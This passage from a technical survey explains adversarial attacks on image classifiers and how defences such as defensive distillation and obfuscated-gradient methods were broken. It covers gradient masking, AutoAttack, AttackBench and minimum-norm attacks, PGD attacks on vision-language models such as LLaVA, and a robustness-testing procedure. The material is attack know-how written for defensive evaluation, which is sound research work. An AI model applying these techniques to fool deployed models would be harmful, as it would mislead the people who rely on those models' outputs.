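The paper also states that the L-infinity attack can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. That changes each value by one brightness level, or about 0.004, which matches the mean for untargeted attacks. Random targets needed 0.006 on average, and the least likely class needed 0.01, or between two and three levels. These changes are still tiny, but on average they are larger than the paper's claim about any label implies.

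The L0 attack changed many more pixels on ImageNet than on MNIST, but a much smaller share of each image. On average, it changed 16 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit (2%) and 410 pixels in a 299 by 299 ImageNet photograph (less than 0.5%). When the target was the least likely class, the ImageNet average rose to 5,200 pixels.

Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. The saliency map attack had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the same test, but none of the new attack's images resembled the target digit. A stronger attack succeeds well before the image looks like its target, so the earlier shapes came partly from unnecessary changes.

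These comparisons show that the attack outperforms earlier ones, but not how close its adversarial examples are to the minimum possible distance from the original image. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) checks this by taking an adversarial example from the Carlini and Wagner attack and using Reluplex, a program that can prove facts about a network, to search for the closest one that exists. The tests covered L-infinity distance and L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), but not L2. Each combination of network and distance was tested on 90 pairs of image and target class, and Reluplex timed out on some of them even though the networks were small.

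### What the attack costs

The new L2 and L-infinity attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, though only about 10 times as long as the iterated sign method. The L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised version of the saliency map attack. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times, because only some of their programs processed many images at once. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

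That is fast enough to fool a classifier but far too slow for adversarial training, because each image takes nine runs of 10,000 steps. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) compares this number of steps with that of a later attack, which runs for between 100 and 1,000. The published settings for the Carlini and Wagner attack assume a much longer run, so testing it with only 100 steps required a search for new learning rates and values of c on each dataset.

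Most of the attack's computation goes into choosing c. The attack was the slowest to converge in the L2 tests on MNIST in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) because c needs such careful tuning. Papernot and colleagues suggest fixing c to save time, which replaces nine runs with one. The attacker then has to guess a value large enough for the attack to succeed but not so large that it enlarges the perturbation.

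In 2022, Carlini called the attack too complicated. Adam, the 10,000 steps, the search over c and the tanh substitution had each improved it by about 5%, but together they made it slow and hard to understand. Carlini still thinks the paper was right to rely on gradient descent instead of special-purpose tricks, but now prefers the simpler PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues.

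## Why did defensive distillation seem to work, and how did it fail?

Carlini and Wagner built their three attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method meant to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples for a network. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that the defence cut the success rate of the saliency map attack on MNIST from about 95% to 0.5%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had shown that the adversarial examples still existed; the defence had only made the gradients useless for finding them.

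### Training on softened labels

Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network labels each training image with the probability it assigns to each class, and the small one learns from those labels. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% 7, 40% 1", which shows that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and hoped the softer labels would stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely.

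The method adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as new labels.
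3. Train a second network of the same design on the new labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues argued that a high temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input. The derivative of a probability with respect to pixel j is

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T)·pᵢ·Σₗ pₗ(∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ),

which shrinks as T grows if the logits stay the same. Step 4 removes T again, but they expected the low sensitivity to remain in the weights, and said that this needed further analysis. The weak point is the condition about the logits, because training at a high temperature changes them.

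They also noted that if training in step 3 were perfect, the second network would output the same probabilities as the first. The two networks would then have the same adversarial examples, so any real gain in robustness had to come from imperfect training.

### What the first tests measured

The team attacked 100 images from each dataset, aiming for all nine wrong classes with each image and changing at most 112 input values per attempt. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each dataset that succeeded.

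| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Soft labels at T = 1 gave almost no protection, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from the temperature.

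The average share of pixels that the attack had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.29%, so the second average probably comes mostly from failed searches and doesn't measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.3, the attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

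### Logits too large for the arithmetic

Suppose that an ordinary two-class network gives an image the logits (2.5, −2.5). A network trained at T = 100 divides its logits by 100 before computing the loss, so it needs logits of (250, −250) to reach the same probabilities. At test time the division stops, but the logits remain large:

| Network | Logits | Temperature | Probability of the wrong class |
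|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2.5, −2.5) | 1 | 0.0067 |
| Distilled, during training | (250, −250) | 100 | 0.0067 |
| Distilled, in use | (250, −250) | 1 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the last probability as 0 and the probability of the correct class as exactly 1. Their derivatives also become zero. But multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary between the classes, which lies where the two logits are equal. The same thing happened to the four-input classifier when its weights grew a hundredfold.

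Carlini and Wagner measured the effect on real networks by summing the absolute values of the logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482, or 83 times as much, for one distilled at T = 100.

Papernot and colleagues had already found that, at T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother network. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so many of these gradients were probably zeros produced by rounding.

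### Why the earlier attacks failed

The L-BFGS search stopped because its loss had no usable gradient. In exact arithmetic, the logarithm in a targeted cross-entropy loss would cancel the softmax's flattening, but a program that computes the probability first rounds it to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again with their margin loss. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also restores a usable gradient.

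They explain DeepFool's failure the same way, which makes sense for a version that works with probabilities. But in the version that works with logits, multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the estimated distance to the boundary.

The saliency map attack has two versions. Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled networks with the version that uses probabilities, which had the same rounding problem. The original version uses logits, which don't vanish, but it failed too. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the attack treating all changes in logits as equally important. If changing a useful pixel raises a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90, that class's probability stays practically zero, but the attack may reject the pixel because of the increase. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger. That can't be the whole explanation, because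 multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change how the attack ranks pixels. Distillation must also have changed how the logits vary relative to one another.

The fast gradient sign method fails at first because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. Rescaling the logits should fix this, but Carlini and Wagner say that distillation still resists the attack afterwards and that they can't explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's note, which reports that the attack failed but doesn't mention rescaling. The attack may still fail after rescaling because the loss curves too much for a single long step, as it did for the four-input classifier with an added hidden unit.

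### Breaking the defence by rescaling

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published the first break in July 2016. They repaired the saliency map attack by dividing the logits by T and taking derivatives of the resulting probabilities. They also scored each pixel q by

2·∂p_t/∂x_q − Σⱼ ∂pⱼ/∂x_q,

where t is the target class, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the sum in this formula is zero. The score is therefore just twice the rate at which the pixel raises the target's probability, and the best pair of pixels would simply be the two best single pixels. The expensive search over pairs had become unnecessary.

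Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.6% of the image's 784 pixels (the paper reports 4.7%, based on 768 pixels). On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not quite fair, since they tuned the attack for distilled networks.

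Carlini and Wagner's three later attacks needed no changes to work on distilled networks. The margin loss uses the logits directly, and if these are 100 times larger, the search for the constant c can return a value 100 times smaller. All three attacks succeeded every time on networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives mean distances for random target classes.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
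|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That conclusion is fair for MNIST but slightly overstated for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance rose by about 80%. Even so, an L2 distance of 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of less than three brightness levels out of 255.

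Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old saliency map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the mean distance from the original images to the adversarial examples was −0.05. Higher temperatures had therefore made the networks harder to attack with the old method, but had not moved their decision boundaries further from the images.

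### Getting in through another network

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one, raising κ so that the ordinary network misclassified them with more confidence. Transfer reached about 100% at κ = 40, compared with κ = 20 when the second network was undefended, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

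Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the defence by transfer and with stronger optimisation. Their revised version keeps T at 1 throughout. It runs the first network many times with random units switched off, measures how much the logits vary, and trains the second network to put uncertain images in an extra outlier class. On MNIST, transferred attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the new version doesn't mask its gradients. Accuracy on ordinary digits was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence, and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called the results preliminary.

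Some papers still compare new defences with the original defensive distillation. *Trans-defense* (2025), which proposes a filter for removing perturbations from images, lists it among competing "state-of-the-art" defences. Outperforming defensive distillation is weak evidence of robustness, because it was broken in 2016.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation was one of many defences that failed because they relied on gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on what Athalye et al. call obfuscated gradients, a form of masking caused by the defence's design. (A network can also learn to mask its gradients, as in one-step adversarial training.) Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the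 other partly.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, or because of numerical errors like those in distillation. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the real encoding on the forward pass but uses a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, BPDA reduced accuracy from the reported 50% to 0%. The defenders reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, because the combined network had trained only against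 a weak attack.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One ImageNet defence resized and padded every image at random. Its developers thought attacking all the possible choices would be computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their best attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell to 0%.

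Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation so many times that backpropagating through it produces values that are close to zero or extremely large. This can happen with defences that "purify" an image by searching for a similar, more natural one. The attacker can use BPDA here too, or search directly among the images that the purifier would leave unchanged. Attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of one such defence, PixelDefend, from the reported 46% to 9%.

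Only two of the nine defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients. These were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a related method, and the team couldn't reduce the reported accuracy of either.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones. The iterated attack should be stronger, so it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
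- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, even though the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
- Random sampling within ε, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger ε doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

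Distilled networks showed the second sign because adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled them when direct attacks had failed. Thermometer encoding also showed it, because examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the defenders' own white-box attack left it at 80%.

Some researchers routinely test for the second sign. Pan ran all of AutoAttack on the networks trained with averaged weights, and its other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, found no adversarial examples that its two versions of PGD had missed. This is consistent with the gradients being unmasked but doesn't prove that they are. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had started to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients aren't masked, although the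 list doesn't cover every case of masking. Their warning concerns defences that add random noise inside the network.

Gradients can also vanish in networks with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three ordinary convolutional networks showed the third sign, resisting PGD and two similar attacks on some images even when the attacks had no limit. The team traced this to numerical instability, which made backpropagation return gradients of zero. A loss based on the difference between the two logits solved the problem, as it had for distillation.

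The PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had nearly flat scores, although nobody had designed them to resist gradient-based attacks. This is evidence against Mahmood and colleagues' belief that all previous cases of gradient masking involved a defence.

The ballot attack also had to survive printing and scanning, which weakened it greatly. It still worked some of the time, and in a close race even a 5% success rate could change the winner.

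### Designing the attack for the defence

Carlini and Wagner's first note advised researchers to find out why an attack fails on a new defence and whether a small change would make it work. Athalye and colleagues made this a requirement. They define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but they still broke all thirteen defences they studied.

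Two of the thirteen failed for reasons close to those seen in 2016. One passed its output through the function log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the function broke the defence. The other, k-Winners-Take-All, was meant to destroy gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero, so that the logits jump when the image changes slightly. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to find the overall slope, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

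An attack with useful gradients can still fail if it optimises for the wrong goal. A third defence rejected images whose logits changed too much when it added random noise. It caught images from PGD, which tends to produce unusually confident mistakes, and from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which stops so close to the decision boundary that noise can undo the misclassification. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the image's logits match those of a real picture from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images.

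They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single method would have broken all thirteen defences. A defence from 2024 that combines predictions from several layers and several noisy, resized copies of the image supports this. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* traces its masking to the random noise and to CrossMax, the rule that combines the predictions. The table shows how accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 fell as the team adapted its attack:

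| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Made on a copy that averages the predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

Defensive distillation looked convincing partly because perturbations against it resembled the target class, as they often do for robust networks. These results show that a network can have gradients that produce such perturbations and still be easy to fool.

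Some defences keep most of their accuracy under adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each image before classification. One did well against direct gradient attacks but collapsed when the attackers used BPDA or avoided the defence's gradients. Two others that rebuilt more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. However, at a perturbation size of 16/255, BPDA sometimes beat the direct attack on these two, which suggests some gradient masking at that size.

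Attackers also make mistakes. The first report on the 2024 ensemble defence overstated the defence's weakness because the attack ran in several stages and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The defence's developer found the error. For the corrected version, the team saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the originals.

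## Which attacks measure robustness best today?

Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, rather than with any one of the founding attacks. The strongest tests of 2026 combine several newer minimum-norm attacks. Most of these methods reuse parts of the founding attacks.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that doesn't need tuning for each new defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they traced many inflated robustness figures to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss commonly used with projected gradient descent (PGD).

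Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets its own step size. The attacker chooses only the number of steps, which is 100 in AutoAttack. Under L-infinity distance it works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to take a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.
2. At each step, combine three-quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one, and remember the image with the highest loss so far.
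3. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous check left the step size alone.
4. After halving, return to the best image found so far and continue from there.

The large early steps explore the permitted region and the small later ones refine the best point.

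Croce and Hein also changed the loss. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when logits are large, as they did with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes that dependence:

DLR = −(Z_y − Z_m) / (Z₁ − Z₃).

Here y is the correct class, m is the highest-scoring other class, and Z₁ and Z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are (5, 3, 1), with the correct class first, the loss is −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if they grow to (500, 300, 100). The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't be used to test a detector that only separates malicious files from harmless ones.

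The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. These are average accuracies under attack for 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | PGD with momentum and a fixed step of ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

AutoAttack runs APGD twice and adds two attacks of other kinds:

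| Component | How it searches | Debt to earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted, within ε | PGD's projected steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Aims in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes | PGD's steps and Carlini and Wagner's margin |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | Looks for the smallest perturbation, with the same nine targets | DeepFool's flat approximation of the boundary |
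| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | None of the gradient methods |

FAB also corrects DeepFool's main weakness by moving toward the boundary point closest to the original image, rather than the one closest to the current perturbed image. AutoAttack counts a network as correct on an image only if all four of its attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers and measured lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The attacks in AutoAttack often failed on different networks. For example, one CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the attacks, although it uses no gradients.

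For one MNIST network, AutoAttack's result must be nearly exact, because the attack left an accuracy of 93.96% and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%. Most networks have no such proof, and AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples. It left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.50% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced that defence's accuracy to 0.16%. FAB didn't fool that network on any extra images. Croce and Hein reasonably recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

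### Minimum-norm attacks without the constant c

The Carlini and Wagner attack is slow because the best constant c differs from image to image. On MNIST alone it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. That paper's attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), doesn't use c. At each step the attacker moves along the gradient of the loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to a set length. If the last image fooled the network, the attacker reduces that length by a fixed percentage, and otherwise increases it by the same percentage. DDN took less than ten minutes to run untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with more than 35 hours for the Carlini and Wagner attack, and gave better results.

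DDN works only for L2 distance. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L-infinity. It first estimates the distance to the boundary with DeepFool's formula and uses that estimate as its limit.

FMN then takes projected gradient steps on the margin loss within that limit. It tightens the limit after each success and loosens it after each failure, by smaller and smaller percentages, so the image settles close to the boundary. Unlike DDN, which forces every perturbation to the full length of the limit, FMN allows shorter ones. This matters most for attacks that change only a few pixels.

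### AttackBench puts 102 implementations to the same test

Papers that introduce attacks usually compare them with older ones, but the networks and amounts of computation differ from paper to paper. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks under the same conditions. The implementations came from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. All 102 attacked five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them defended, and 35 also attacked four ImageNet networks. That makes 650 experiments, although the paper reports 815.

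Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting every forward or backward pass as one query, which allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to search for the smallest working ε within the same limit, so they ran about ten times with fewer steps each. The limit puts the Carlini and Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because its published settings can take 180,000 passes and the team shortened it to fit.

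To score the attacks, the team first recorded the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. They then plotted accuracy against ε, once for the attack and once for these best results. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the distance at which the best results bring accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%.

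Suppose a network classifies two images correctly and the smallest known perturbations are 0.2 and 0.4. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the best results. It scores (0.4 − 0.35)/(0.4 − 0.30), or 50%, although its perturbations are only 17% larger in total. Fairly small differences in distance can therefore produce a middling score.

The table gives average scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. For each founding attack, it uses the best implementation that fooled every network on at least 85% of the images.

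| Distance | Highest score | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Fast gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | 66.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| L1 | Primal-dual proximal gradient descent, 93.2 | 55.6 | Not tested | 28.2 |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 38.2 |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | 93.2 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

PGD is still close to the best attack under L-infinity, the distance most people use it for. The basic iterative method, which has no random start, did slightly better, at 94.6. The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack scored 96.0 on the undefended network but 58.2 on one with a provable defence. Its L-infinity version varied even more, scoring 94.9 on one network and 0.6 on another. On average, that version did no better than the one-step method, which used only about 60 passes per image, including the search for ε.

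In nearly all the leading attacks, step length does not depend on the size of the gradient, and all the top-ranked ones vary the step size. No attack scored 100, so each missed perturbations that another found.

### The same attack can give very different results

The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Under L2, the basic iterative method averaged 88.3 in Foolbox and 22.5 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Under L1, the original APGD program scored 90.9 and the Toolbox version 25.6. Cinà and colleagues traced the L1 gap to a default setting. The Toolbox version starts from five random points instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller values of ε.

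Another implementation of APGD, from the Torchattacks library, stopped after a single forward pass when given images in batches, but it was among the best when run on one image at a time.

This failure also shows that scores for implementations that often fail are unreliable. On the undefended network, the program's only "successes" were the 5.2% of images that the network misclassifies anyway. The program should score 0 under the published formula, but the results table lists 66.

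### What the founding attacks are still good for

The fast gradient sign method is too weak to measure robustness, but it remains useful for adversarial training that takes little compute and as a check on stronger attacks, which should always beat it. PGD is a good basis for an attack adapted to a particular defence, because it is short and easy to change. DeepFool gives a quick, rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, but only when the gradients are sound; it scored about 1 on AttackBench's k-Winners-Take-All network.

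The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack can still be used to check another attack's results on an undefended network, and its κ setting is useful for making examples that transfer to other networks. The saliency map attack selects inputs in a way that suits data whose features are either present or absent. The L-BFGS search is mainly of historical interest, since newer attacks find adversarial examples with far less computation.

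### Combining minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack tests one value of ε at a time, but which of two networks is more robust can depend on ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built sets of attacks that estimate the whole curve of accuracy against ε. They chose from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Most could restart from five random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

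The team divided the queries among the attacks greedily, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack would raise the AttackBench score most per added query, until the total reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

| Distance | Average score, AutoAttack | Average score, 12,000-query set | Networks on which the set did at least as well |
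|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so the team ran it at ten values of ε and joined the points with straight lines. At the single ε that each benchmark normally uses, the new sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under L2 but on only five under L-infinity. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack's L2 test and 15.5% under the new one.

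AutoAttack is still a good choice for the standard L-infinity figure, for which it used at most about 6,700 queries per image on the 13 networks. The new attack sets are better for L2 or for a full curve, but they contain only gradient attacks, so they can't replace Square Attack when a defence masks its gradients.

The curves also show how much a ranking depends on ε. As the team varied the L2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. One network came first under L-infinity when the team compared whole curves, but two others beat it at the usual limit of 8/255.

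### The best robust accuracies

In 2026 the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Scionis and colleagues didn't include that network among the 30 they tested, but their July results cover more distances. The table shows the network that did best under AutoAttack in each case, tested on 1,000 images.

| Images | Distance and limit | AutoAttack | 12,000-query set |
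|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, 12 | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | L2, 3 | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | L1, 40 | 40.9% | 40.7% |

These are different networks, and robustness under one distance is a poor guide to robustness under the others. The CIFAR-10 network with 52.0% under L1 had only 35.5% under L-infinity.

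### Do L1 attacks need large changes to a few pixels?

An L1 limit restricts the total change to an image but not how the attacker spreads it, and L1 attacks tend to change a few pixel values a lot. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether the attacks need to do this. They added a cap on the change to any one value and ran three attacks on six standard networks, with total L1 limits of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

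In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The median preserved was 97%, and the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. Large changes to single pixels are therefore mostly unnecessary, at least against undefended networks. However, against two networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, APGD had to run without a cap, perhaps because such training already protects them from small changes spread over many pixels.

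The attack has to apply the cap on perturbation size while it searches. On CIFAR-10, FMN fooled a network on about 92% of images when it applied a cap of 16/255 at every step. When it ran without the cap and the finished perturbations were clipped, the rate was 3.83%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate elsewhere.

Against an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap on the perturbation and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. Repeated runs on another ImageNet network narrowed a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

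### Attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. If its weights are public, an attacker can compute the gradient of the answer's word probabilities with respect to the pixels, as with a classifier. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on the image input of two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and scored the answers on part of VQA v2, a collection of questions about photographs.

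PGD lowered the accuracy of both models. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the perturbations were large. Fox and colleagues conclude that good benchmark results don't guarantee robustness. The comparison between the two models is less certain, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose, and PGD may have worked less well on one of them. A stronger attack, such as APGD with a margin loss, could help settle the comparison.

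### How to run a robustness test

These results suggest the following procedure for an image classifier:

1. Choose the distance and ε, and express both on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. Put any normalisation inside the network so that the attack changes real pixel values.
2. Run AutoAttack at the standard ε. If the network makes random choices, average the gradient over about 20 passes at each step, as Croce and Hein did.
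3. Run at least two minimum-norm attacks for 1,000 steps each and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. FMN suits L-infinity, DDN suits L2 and σ-zero suits L0.
4. Use these smallest perturbations to plot accuracy against ε.
5. Use two losses, cross-entropy and either the margin or the DLR loss, and compute them from the logits.
6. Double the number of steps, then add five random restarts and runs aimed at the nine likeliest wrong classes. Continue until the curve stops falling. L1 tests need this most, since they gained most from extra queries in *Adversarial Frontiers*.
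7. Save the finished images with whole brightness levels, and use a separate program to check their distances and predicted classes.
8. If the defence has an unusual part, such as a filter or a random step, design an attack for it.

More computation can only lower a defence's curve, so if a new defence's curve is already below an older one's at every ε after a short test, the long test is unnecessary.

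Several checks can show that an attack has failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures caused by the shape of the loss, such as masked gradients, from failures in the attack's own search. One common search failure is a programming mistake in which the attack returns the image from its last step, even if that image no longer fools the network and an earlier one did. The paper found this mistake in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks, four popular libraries. Evaluators can detect it by recording whether the network misclassifies the image at each step and looking for runs that succeed along the way but not at the end. They can fix it by keeping the best image from any step.

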